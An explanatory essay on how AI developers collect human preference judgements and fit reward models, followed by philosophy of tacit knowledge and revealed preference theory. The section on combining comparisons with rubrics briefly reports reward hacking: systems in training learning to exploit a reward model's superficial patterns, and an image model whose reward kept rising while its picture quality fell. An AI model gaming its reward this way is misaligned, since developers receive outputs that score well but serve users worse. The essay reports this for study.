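# Eliciting tacit judgements from annotators who cannot state their criteria

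## What are annotators asked to do, and what makes a judgement tacit?

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgement. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developers then pay people, called annotators, to read its answers and say which are better, and they adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind the annotators preferred. A criterion is any feature of an answer that makes an annotator judge it better or worse. A protocol is the procedure for collecting the judgements, which sets what the annotator sees, what she is asked and in what form she may reply. Often she can easily state her criteria, because the answer got a date wrong or ignored half of the question. In other cases she has a clear preference but cannot explain it. It is then hard to know whether her choice reflects knowledge that she cannot put into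 words, or little knowledge at all.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague's father has died, adds that the father used to send tomatoes from his garden into the office, and asks for a short condolence message. The model writes two. Message A reads, "I was so sorry to hear about your dad. I keep thinking of those tomatoes. Please don't feel you have to reply." Message B reads, "Please accept my deepest condolences on the loss of your father. He is in a better place now, and time will heal. Do let me know if there is anything I can do." An annotator picks A within a few seconds. When her supervisor asks why, she says that it sounds right and has nothing to add.

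### From a choice to a score

Her task was a pairwise comparison, in which an annotator says which of two outputs is better. The protocol could instead have asked her to rate a single message, for example from 1 to 5. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the usual name for this kind of training), that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Many protocols also ask how much better the winner is. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator has to favour one output. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. The record of the condolence job contains only the user's request, the two messages and a mark against A. It omits her explanation, "It sounds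 right", and would have omitted a page of excellent reasons too.

Training a model takes far more judgements than any group of people could supply, so developers fit a second model to the judgements they have. This reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r, meant to be high where annotators would approve. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

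P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives message A a score of 2.4 and message B a score of 1.4. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a score of 2.4 has no meaning by itself.

Training uses the same formula to work back from choices to scores. For each recorded choice, the developers' software computes the probability that the current scores gave to the message the annotator picked. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. The software then adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of choices. Nobody has to list in advance the features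 that matter, which makes the method attractive when annotators cannot explain themselves. A criterion that no one has put into words can still affect the scores, as long as it affects the choices. So can a criterion that everyone would be embarrassed to admit to, such as a liking for longer answers.

The 73% could mean that 73 in every 100 annotators would always prefer A and the other 27 would always prefer B. It could also mean that each annotator wavers, picking A about three times in four. The formula gives the same gap in both cases.

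### Where the method came from

Several groups had tried learning from human comparisons before 2017, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up. They wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. In their best-known case, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips without being given a reward function, the formula that ordinarily defines success in such training. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

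The backflip and the standard robot tasks in the 2017 work established that comparisons can teach a machine a goal, but they leave open whether comparisons can teach a goal that the judges could not have stated. The researchers judged the backflip themselves and knew what they were after. The goal could also be written as a formula. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues, as a baseline. For the standard robot tasks, the contractors who made the comparisons had written criteria. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and height breaks a tie.

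Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. In tests with computer-generated feedback, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither format was reliably better on Atari games. Judges could also mark a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which dropped the pair. When fitting the judgements, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the 73% in the example above to about 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap grows.

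When this work moved from robots to conversation, the judgements became much more like the condolence case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired crowdworkers to chat with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. In one task, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in another, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers expected human feedback to work best where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", and they mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

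The judgement was left mostly, but not entirely, to the workers. They had instructions on screen and a longer page with worked examples. Some of the instructions were close to rules, telling workers never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics, to distrust any link, and to mark down idle chatter. The rest told them to "use your overall judgment" and look for the help that a friend or an expert would give. One passage, which applies directly to condolences, describes helpfulness as "subtle" because a person who describes a difficult personal situation may want empathy, while a person with a practical question wants a short answer. The instructions leave the worker to decide what empathy should sound like.

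Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs and found that the two groups agreed roughly 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They call this agreement poor. It could come from different standards, carelessness or pairs that were close in quality, and they noticed that workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores from their reviewers. Yet reward models trained on the workers' choices picked the right answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people had averaged 75%. Presumably many individual errors cancelled out, leaving something the workers shared. We can't tell from these figures whether the workers could have said what it was.

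### Comparisons and rubrics together

In 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly combined such choices with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the resulting reward as a weighted sum: score the answer on each criterion, multiply by the criterion's weight, add up. A rubric for the condolence request might give 3 points for expressing sympathy, 2 for mentioning something particular about the father and 1 for assuming no religious belief. Message A gets 6 and message B gets 3, which is the annotator's verdict with reasons attached. But "So sorry. Great tomatoes, though" also gets 6. Usually another language model does the scoring, and some methods write a fresh checklist for every request. (Whether rubrics sharpen or distort human judgement is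 a matter for evidence that comes later.)

Developers still use the choices alongside the lists. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes combining three reward sources for general conversation, where one of the stated aims is "emotional intelligence". Fixed rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Trained reward models give steady signals, but a system in training can learn to exploit their superficial patterns. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit this way, but their verdicts vary more. The developers also used replies by expert human writers as examples of style, because training on machine-written text alone tended to make replies verbose and formulaic, like the condolence in Message B.

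*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail, for image generation, why one source is not enough. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to about 5 million human votes. The votes captured overall appeal but mostly did not reflect whether a picture contained everything the user had asked for. When the team trained an image model on the votes alone, its reward kept rising while the quality of its pictures levelled off and then fell. So they added checklists, with 182,000 yes-or-no questions for 10,000 requests, and detectors for known tricks. A detector that fires cancels any positive reward the picture got from the votes, but a picture gets no reward for avoiding the trick. One model trained on the mixture gained 69 points on a public leaderboard of human votes, which on the usual conversion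 means winning about 60% of contests against its earlier version. The researchers work for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard.

Annotators can apply some criteria to a single item but can apply others only by comparing items. Ban and colleagues could detect garbled lettering in one image, but to decide whether a picture had become too photographic, they had to compare it with a picture from the untrained model. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, divides its criteria similarly. It scores each report separately for responsiveness to the question and compares reports side by side for reasoning and synthesis. For evidence it uses both methods, with 106 checks on single reports and 38 guidelines for comparing two.

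In another arrangement, people make their choices first and the list of criteria is derived from them. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with emotional support and so is closest to the condolence case, trains a model to write a rubric for each conversation. The model gets a higher reward when its rubric favours the reply that people had preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does much the same for research reports, and notes that human comparisons are the only direct link between its training signal and what people think of the reports. The final reward here is a written rubric, but the rubric is judged by whether it agrees with choices that nobody explained.

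The largest developers have not disclosed how much they rely on each ingredient. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. In his lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as "Which tone is kinder?"

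### What "it sounds right" can mean

The supervisor can learn almost nothing from the annotator's choice of message A and her remark, because several quite different states of mind would produce the same choice and remark. These states of mind call for different protocols.

The annotator may have an *unstated criterion*, one that she has not put into words but could if asked about it. Message B says that the father is in a better place. When asked whether that matters, she answers at once that nobody knows what the family believes, and a colleague should not presume. The question "Why did you pick A?" was too broad to bring this out. The narrower question may have suggested the answer to her, but if it did not, better interview questions are enough to elicit her criterion.

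The interview would not reveal an *unrecognised criterion*. Suppose she judges two hundred more pairs, and an observer who tabulates her choices finds that she nearly always picks the message that asks nothing of the bereaved person (no request for a reply, no "let me know"). When the observer asks what guides her, she says warmth. The observer can infer the criterion from her choices and state it in a sentence, but she cannot name it. A single pair would not be enough to identify it, because message A is also shorter and more specific than B. The observer needs pairs in which those features do not occur together. Such pairs might show that she was picking the shorter message all along, a criterion she would probably disown on hearing of it.

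An *uncodifiable judgement* is one that no finite list of rules would reproduce in every case. Suppose the observer writes down "mention something particular about the person who died", which fits the tomatoes. In the next pair, the particular thing is the motorbike that the man died on, and the annotator rejects it immediately. The observer adds an exception for anything connected with the death. But in another case, the widow has asked her friends to talk about the motorbike because he loved it, and the annotator wants it included. If every list, however long, eventually fails in this way, the judgement is uncodifiable. Nobody can check every list, though. A rubric that has failed ten times may need only an eleventh clause, so its failures show that it is incomplete but are much weaker evidence that no rubric could succeed.

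An annotator may be unable to name the criteria behind a judgement or unable to codify it as a rule, and either can happen without the other. An annotator who picks the shorter message without realising it is following a simple rule. Someone else might name everything that bears on a condolence (tact, honesty, how close the sender was, how the person died) and still have no rule for weighing these against each other. A *tacit judgement* is a stable judgement that cannot be codified, or whose criteria the judge does not recognise. A judgement is not tacit merely because its criteria have not been stated.

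The word "stable" also excludes cases where she has no settled judgement. Suppose she sees the same pair next week with B on the left, and this time picks B and says that it sounds right. Her self-agreement, the rate at which she gives the same answer to the same item, may be no better than chance. Decision researchers call a preference "constructed" when people form it while answering, so that it depends on how the question is presented. In that case her choice rests on no criterion for condolences, and even skilful questioning won't find one, though she may well offer one to be polite.

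Protocols differ in how they handle undecided annotators. Christiano and colleagues gave them a "can't tell" button. Bai and colleagues told workers to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, and excluded every comparison with the weakest strength of preference from the data. Both safeguards work only if the annotator notices that she is undecided. If she is sure of A one week and equally sure of B the next, both choices enter the training set with full weight.

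## Can someone know what is good or right without being able to state a rule?

An old man about to have emergency surgery asks a senior nurse whether he is going to be all right. She knows that about half of such patients die, but she tells him, "You'll be fine, and I'll be here when you wake up." Two days later, a frightened woman asks her the same thing. The woman has until the evening to decide whether to have an operation, and the nurse tells her the odds. A student nurse who saw both conversations asks her how she knows when a comforting lie is all right. The senior nurse says that you have to look at the patient.

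If her verdicts are consistent and colleagues she respects nearly always share them, she is in much the same position as the annotator who preferred one condolence message and could say only that it sounded right. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person knows something, what kind of knowledge it would be, and whether a student could learn it by watching.

### Polanyi on skills and faces

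Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that knowledge people can't put into words was everywhere. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cyclists. A person can ride a bicycle just as well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. She must know how to coordinate her muscle movements, since riding consists of them, but she can't tell anyone what they are. His other main example is recognising faces. Any description of a friend would fit millions of strangers, yet we pick the friend out at a glance. British police at the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even then they had only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

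Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of a thing. We attend to the face by relying on its features. He calls our awareness of the face focal and our awareness of the features subsidiary, and he holds that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. So a person may know the features only through what they add to the whole, and be unable to describe them separately when asked.

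People can rely on features they cannot name even when those features are easy to describe. Polanyi cites experiments by Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Their criterion was very simple, and anyone could see it once an experimenter had pointed it out. In an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, however, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and telling them about the twitch would not have let them feel it.

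Polanyi's best-known sentence, from a later book, is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a survey of the idea, points out that this defines the tacit only negatively, so the definition depends on what counts as telling. Polanyi's standard for telling is demanding. If a pupil has to discover something by her own effort in order to follow an instruction, then in his view her teacher has not told her that thing. Medical students, for example, read lists of symptoms in textbooks but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside. Similarly, the student can learn from the nurse's two conversations, but she has to work out for herself what the nurse was relying on. Polanyi accepts that this standard makes almost all knowledge partly tacit. So even if the nurse's judgement is tacit in his sense, a good observer might still be able to write it down.

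### Ryle's regress

The nurse's silence looks suspicious if we assume that a person acts intelligently only by first thinking of some truth about how to act. Gilbert Ryle had already attacked this assumption in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He calls anyone who holds it an intellectualist and argues that if it were true, no one could act intelligently.

1. An act is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition (a statement that is true or false) about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
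2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which people can do well or badly.
3. So considering a proposition intelligently requires an earlier act of considering, which requires a still earlier one, without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series before acting, so nobody ever acts intelligently.

Ryle rejects the intellectualist's starting point because people plainly do act intelligently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that philosophers still argue about exactly how to reconstruct his reasoning.

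Ryle has a related argument about applying what one knows. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent might learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he would not see which maxim fitted the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would leave him with the same difficulty. Ryle borrows a similar puzzle from Lewis Carroll, about a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The pupil accepts that too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows.

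Suppose a student nurse is given the rule "you may lie when the patient has nothing left to decide". She still has to notice whether a man on a trolley has anything left to decide. Perhaps he would telephone his daughter if he knew his chances. The nurse has to think of that herself, because the rule doesn't mention it, and if she adds a clause about telephone calls, she will still have to notice other things the rule leaves out.

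Ryle's conclusion is more moderate than people often suppose, because he holds that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His examples of skill include knowing how to "behave at funerals". Cookery writers and logicians extract principles from people who could already cook or reason, but Ryle denies that those people needed the principles to perform. Giving advice also requires being able to abstract and to express oneself, and someone may behave well without these abilities. Dougherty, in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, argues that ethical concerns of this sort mattered to Ryle throughout his career. On Ryle's account, the nurse can judge excellently but be hopeless at explaining how. The student should learn by practising under correction, with a few rules as "banisters for toddlers", which she will stop needing.

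### Knowing a fact without having words for it

The regress arises only if a person must call a truth to mind before she can use it. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to do something is one kind of knowing that something is the case, but they don't think a person has to call this knowledge to mind to use it. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a woman leaving a room turns the knob and pushes. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door, but she does it automatically, without saying so to herself.

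That seems a fair answer to the regress as I have numbered it above, though its opponents have a reply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* concedes that Ryle has no argument against the view that intelligent acts differ from unintelligent ones because they involve states of grasping propositions. It adds that nobody can assume such states from the start without begging the question against him.

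On this account, a cyclist knows a fact about a way of riding. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The phrase reflects the idea that a person can think of one fact in several ways. Stanley and Williamson describe a man who sees someone in a mirror with burning trousers. He believes that the man's trousers are on fire, and only later realises that they are his own. The fact hasn't changed, but he now thinks of it in a way that makes him act.

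It seems that someone could know that a certain stroke is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argues that appealing to practical modes of presentation, or practical ways of thinking about the stroke, does not solve this problem. If a practical way of thinking is defined only as the way that swimmers have and non-swimmers lack, the term names the difference between them but does not explain it.

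Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, though, the nurse may be unable to say anything more. The proposition she knows might be "this is a way to answer him", where "this" refers to what she is doing at that moment, and those words would not help anyone who wasn't there to see it. Showing that she knows a fact would therefore not show that an interview could extract it, because she may lack the words for it. The student could learn from watching that this is a way for the nurse to comfort a patient, and still not know how to do it herself.

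In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins asks instead what prevents people from telling what they know. He calls knowledge relational when they could tell it but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that the other person lacks it. The old man may have begged a doctor that morning not to mention the odds again. The nurse heard him, but she hasn't realised that the student was at lunch and missed it. She would mention it if asked a better question.

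Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays up, but riders can't apply the equations fast enough. Collins suggests that riders might be able to if gravity were so weak that a bicycle fell very slowly. The nurse's timing and tone of voice are probably somatic knowledge too, and the student will need to rehearse them.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one through traffic, which requires a feel for local habits about eye contact and who gives way. People use the same sort of knowledge to judge whether "you'll be fine" is a lie or just the expected thing to say to a patient on a trolley. Collins thinks this is the kind of tacit knowledge that nobody knows how to make fully explicit. Examples from one ward will teach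 the student what people on that ward accept now, and she may have to learn again if she moves abroad.

### McDowell's case against a moral code

None of this shows that a complete set of rules for comforting patients is impossible. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that such a set is impossible, as part of a view of ethics he takes from Aristotle. He begins with a kind person, who behaves kindly when the situation calls for it because she sees that kindness is called for. McDowell describes this as a reliable sensitivity and counts what she sees as knowledge. She does not have to be articulate. She may think of the act only as "the thing to do", while a more theoretical observer can classify her actions as kind, fair or brave.

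Kindness in his sense involves more than considering people's feelings. A kind person also has to be able to tell when the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even if it will upset them. The woman deciding about her operation is as frightened as the old man, but she has a right to know the odds.

McDowell denies that anyone could write out the general principles we might naturally assume such a person carries in her head and applies to the facts of each case. However subtle the code, he says, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike its own author as wrong, even if she has not changed her mind. The student might amend her rule to cover patients who have nothing to decide and nobody to telephone, and then meet a man who fits that description but said on admission that he would rather be scared than fooled.

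McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, if no formula connects the nurse's verdicts, she is merely reacting to each patient and not applying one standard. A teacher tells a pupil to "add 2", and he correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he did and said before then, including that he was adding 2 each time, fits his understanding of the instruction as well as it fits ours.

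A finite run of correct answers is our only evidence for the mental mechanism that we tend to imagine in a normal pupil, which contains the rule and guarantees the next step. Imagining it therefore gives us no more reason for confidence than the answers already did. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, McDowell says that our judgements agree because we share a sense of what is similar to what. Arithmetic depends on that shared sense as much as ethics does. If we accept this in arithmetic, where there is a formula, we have no good reason to call a judgement arbitrary because it depends on the same sense and has no formula.

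A pupil sees a few examples, hears some talk about them and then judges new ones correctly. McDowell finds this remarkable, but argues that positing a hidden formula would not make it less so, because we would then have to explain how the pupil guessed the formula from so little teaching. He prefers to say that teaching changes which similarities she notices, given the human nature and way of life she shares with her teacher. The student can therefore learn from the nurse's examples, provided she already responds to fear and broken trust much as the nurse does.

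The discussion of Wittgenstein removes an objection to uncodifiable knowledge, but it can't show that such knowledge exists, because its example, "add 2", is itself a formula. For the claim that a moral outlook can't be codified, McDowell relies on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on how implausible a code should seem "to an unprejudiced eye". Someone who doesn't find a code implausible can reply that the student's rule, like a failed rubric, may just need another clause.

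### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy offers a reason why the clauses might never run out. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that a consideration which favours something in one case may carry no weight in another, or may even count against it. In one of his non-moral examples, something looking red to me is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

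Dancy thinks moral reasons work like this too. The falsehood of a statement usually counts against making it, but in a game of bluff it doesn't. And if the old man knows the odds and is asking for a story, the untruth of the nurse's answer may count in its favour, because a true answer would not have given him what he asked for.

Many people would say instead that a lie always makes an act somewhat worse, and that here the comfort outweighed it. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* notes that we usually think we know whether a feature such as a broken promise counts for or against an act, whatever our overall verdict, and so feel free to assume that it counts the same way in new cases. If Dancy is right, that assumption is unsafe. McDowell also rejects the idea of weighing, at least for a fully virtuous person. He says that when duty requires a brave person to face danger, the danger is silenced,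 meaning that it gives her no reason to run away, rather than a reason that her duty outweighs. If the nurse sees the old man's case in this way, the falsehood of her answer gives her no reason to hesitate.

Dancy believes that moral questions have right answers, so his position, known as particularism, is not a form of scepticism. He also thinks that principles can be useful. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, reports that for Dancy a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that may even lead her into error.

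But the way a reason counts can vary from case to case and still follow a short rule, such as "Falsehood counts against a statement unless the listener has agreed to a game of bluff". So Dancy's examples show that simple rules with fixed weights will fail. To show that every finite rule will fail, he also needs the claim that the list of exceptions is endless. Either way, if the student records each of the nurse's conversations as "lie, minus three; comfort, plus five", she will lose the circumstances that decided which way the lie counted.

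### A pattern is not yet a principle

Particularists have to explain how anyone learns right from wrong. Nate Jackson (2016), who defends the view, admits that it would be in serious trouble if it could not make sense of moral education. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith believe that it can't. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* starts from how our verdicts respond to plain facts. We think someone did wrong by breaking a promise, change our minds when we hear that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result.

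They argue that everyone learns to make moral judgements from a finite number of cases and then judges new cases, mostly in agreement with other people. If right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe without using moral words, the old cases would give no guidance about the new ones. They conclude that there must be a descriptive pattern, and that people who judge competently must be tracking it. Their argument allows for a feature to count for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as such changes follow a pattern.

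Suppose the student has observed twenty of the nurse's conversations and can usually predict what she will say in the twenty-first. The student must have learned something from the first twenty that applies to the next, and a particularist who says that right acts have nothing in common can't explain what it was. McDowell can explain it by saying that the cases resemble one another, but that only someone who shares the nurse's concerns would group them together.

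McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no use for the category "tin opener". A child can learn to pick out tin openers from a handful of examples because she knows what it is to want a tin open. The corresponding claim about ethics, which philosophers call shapelessness, is that the acts we call kind or cruel have no unifying similarity that we could describe in neutral terms. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling reason to give up shapelessness in the argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, accepts that neutral descriptions seem unable to capture how we apply evaluative words, but thinks this is explained by more general factors that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, shapelessness would not make moral judgement a special case.

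The two sides agree more than they appear to. A learner can pick up a pattern if the cases are alike in some way she can respond to. To state the pattern as a principle, she would also need words for the likeness, and her statement would have to be short enough to say and complete enough to settle new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give good grounds for believing there is a pattern, but they do not show that anyone could state it as a principle.

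If a person's judgements depend on a finite brain, a finite description of those judgements must exist. A list of what every neuron does might predict the nurse's answers, but she would not recognise it as her reason, and the student could not follow it. The claim that some judgement is uncodifiable is worth arguing about only if it is about rules that people could understand and apply.

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy to explain moral learning, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how it could happen without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a network to test this idea. It reads a short description of an act phrase by phrase and then classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. Each description states who acts (Jack or Jill), whether he or she kills the other or allows the other to die, and then one of six motives or one of eight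 consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267, without programming in any moral rule or any information about which cases were alike. It learned much faster when it had to classify the unfinished description at each stage as well as the whole case.

The network represents each case internally as the activity of 24 units, which can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini found that the permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the cases varied most. The network had sorted cases by similarity as a by-product of learning verdicts.

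The experiment so far favours Dancy, but Guarini finds that contributory standards describe the network's behaviour well. A contributory standard such as "killing is wrong" means that killing always counts towards a verdict of "impermissible", though its weight can vary and other features can outweigh it. So although the network was given no rules, an observer could describe its behaviour with rules of a sort. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini also doubted whether Dancy could explain why some moral analogies are closer than others.

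The experiment is small, and it leaves out the part of moral judgement that McDowell cares about most, which is noticing the relevant features of a situation. The nurse had to notice that the old man kept glancing at the telephone, but Guarini chose the phrases, so the network received every relevant feature already picked out and labelled.

### Does an expert have to explain herself?

On Julia Annas's view, the student was right to ask her question, and a nurse who can only answer "look at the patient" has not finished learning. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Annas compares virtue to practical skills such as playing the piano or wiring a house, and distinguishes a skill from a mere knack. An apprentice electrician who copies his teacher's wiring exactly can wire only that house. To wire a different one, he has to understand why the wires went where they did, so he needs a teacher who can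 explain what she does. He also needs her explanation to surpass her, because otherwise he can't tell her good habits from her bad ones.

Ryle would reply that explaining is one skill and nursing another. But Annas need not ask the nurse for a rule. "He had nothing left to decide, and he was asking for company more than for information" is an account of one case. A student can learn from it what to look for, though it isn't meant to settle every other case. McDowell similarly says that when someone fails to see what a situation requires, we can describe it in a way that helps her to see, even though our words will never amount to a proof. So a person can explain each case without having a set of rules that covers them all.

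Alison Hills also asks for more than correct verdicts. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), she distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. If eating meat is wrong, someone can know this because a trustworthy friend has told her. To understand why, she must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and use the same reasons to reach the right conclusion in similar cases.

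If the nurse tells the student only that it was right to lie to the old man, the student may know that it was right but have no idea what to do about the woman. The nurse handles new cases well but can't explain her judgements, so by Hills's standard she has part of what understanding requires.

Hills thinks explaining matters even for someone who gets the cases right, because she connects understanding with acting for the right reasons and with being able to justify oneself to other people. The old man's daughter may want to know why the nurse told her father that he would be fine. "It felt right" would be a poor answer, however reliable the feeling was, and a student who learned from verdicts alone would have nothing better to offer.

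Peter Railton is more willing to trust the feeling, because he thinks experience has trained it. In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), he draws on research into how people and other animals learn what to expect and adjust when things turn out better or worse. He argues that emotional responses are shaped by this learning. The nurse may have forgotten nearly all of her earlier patients, but her unease at the thought of lying to the woman could still reflect what she learned from hundreds of them, including some who found out that a nurse had deceived them and never again believed what they were told.

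When someone sticks to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding, Railton thinks the verdict may still rest on more than she can recall. But a learned intuition can only be as good as the experience behind it, and some experience teaches very little or teaches the wrong thing. The nurse has told many patients on trolleys that they would be fine. Those who woke up often thanked her. About half of the patients died, and she never heard what they would have done with their last ten minutes if she had told them the truth. If the student learns from the nurse's verdicts, the student's judgements will be missing the same evidence.

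## Does rational choice theory require people to know what they value?

Philosophers who ask whether the nurse knows when to lie want more from her than a record of good verdicts. Economists and decision theorists have usually asked for less. In their standard theory, a person is rational if her choices are consistent in certain ways, even if she cannot say what she values or why.

### Reading values off choices

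Suppose a woman wants a picture for her kitchen, and a market stall has one of a harbour, one of a bowl of lemons and one of a goat. She can't say what she likes about any of them. The stallholder shows her two at a time. She picks the harbour over the lemons, the lemons over the goat, and the harbour over the goat. When he puts out all three, she picks the harbour again. He can now write down her ranking, with the harbour first, the lemons second and the goat third.

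In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices like these, without assuming anything about pleasure or any other feeling. The basic rule of the resulting theory, called revealed preference theory, is that if she picks the harbour when the lemons are also available, she never picks the lemons when the harbour is also available. If she broke this rule, no ranking would fit her choices.

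The ranking doesn't show how much more she likes one picture than another. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit it, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure these differences by offering gambles. The stallholder first needs an event that she considers as likely as not. He offers her a coin toss that wins the harbour on heads and the goat on tails, then swaps the prizes. If she doesn't care which prize goes with which side, she must think heads and tails equally likely. He then offers her a choice between the lemons for certain and the coin toss. She takes the lemons, so their score must be more than halfway from the goat's to the harbour's.

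To place them more exactly, he replaces the coin with a bag of ten tickets. She prefers the lemons to a draw from a bag with six harbour tickets and four goat tickets, but with eight harbour tickets she would rather draw. With seven, she doesn't mind. If the goat counts as 0 and the harbour as 1, then:

u(lemons) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, but once he has set them, the 0.7 is fixed. The 0.7 also predicts choices she hasn't made yet. A coin toss between the harbour and the lemons is worth 0.85 to her, and a bag with eight harbour tickets and two goat tickets is worth 0.8, so she should prefer the coin toss.

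The statistician Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If someone's choices among gambles obey a short list of axioms, then there are probabilities and a utility function for which she always chooses as if she were picking the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Such results are called representation theorems, and they don't require her to have the numbers in her head. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes their attraction, which is that we can work out directly from a person's choices what she prefers and how strongly.

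Reward models rely on the same idea, but allow for mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula is a simple case of what AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. This model multiplies the gap between two scores by β, a measure of how reliably the person picks what she prefers. If β is 0, she chooses at random. The harbour scores 0.3 more than the lemons, so she would pick it 57% of the time with β at 1, and about 95% with β at 10.

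### Hayek on rules that nobody states

Friedrich Hayek had a different reason for not expecting people to explain themselves. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he describes how the price of tin rises when it becomes scarce, and manufacturers use less of it. Their response suits the shortage, even though most of them never learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

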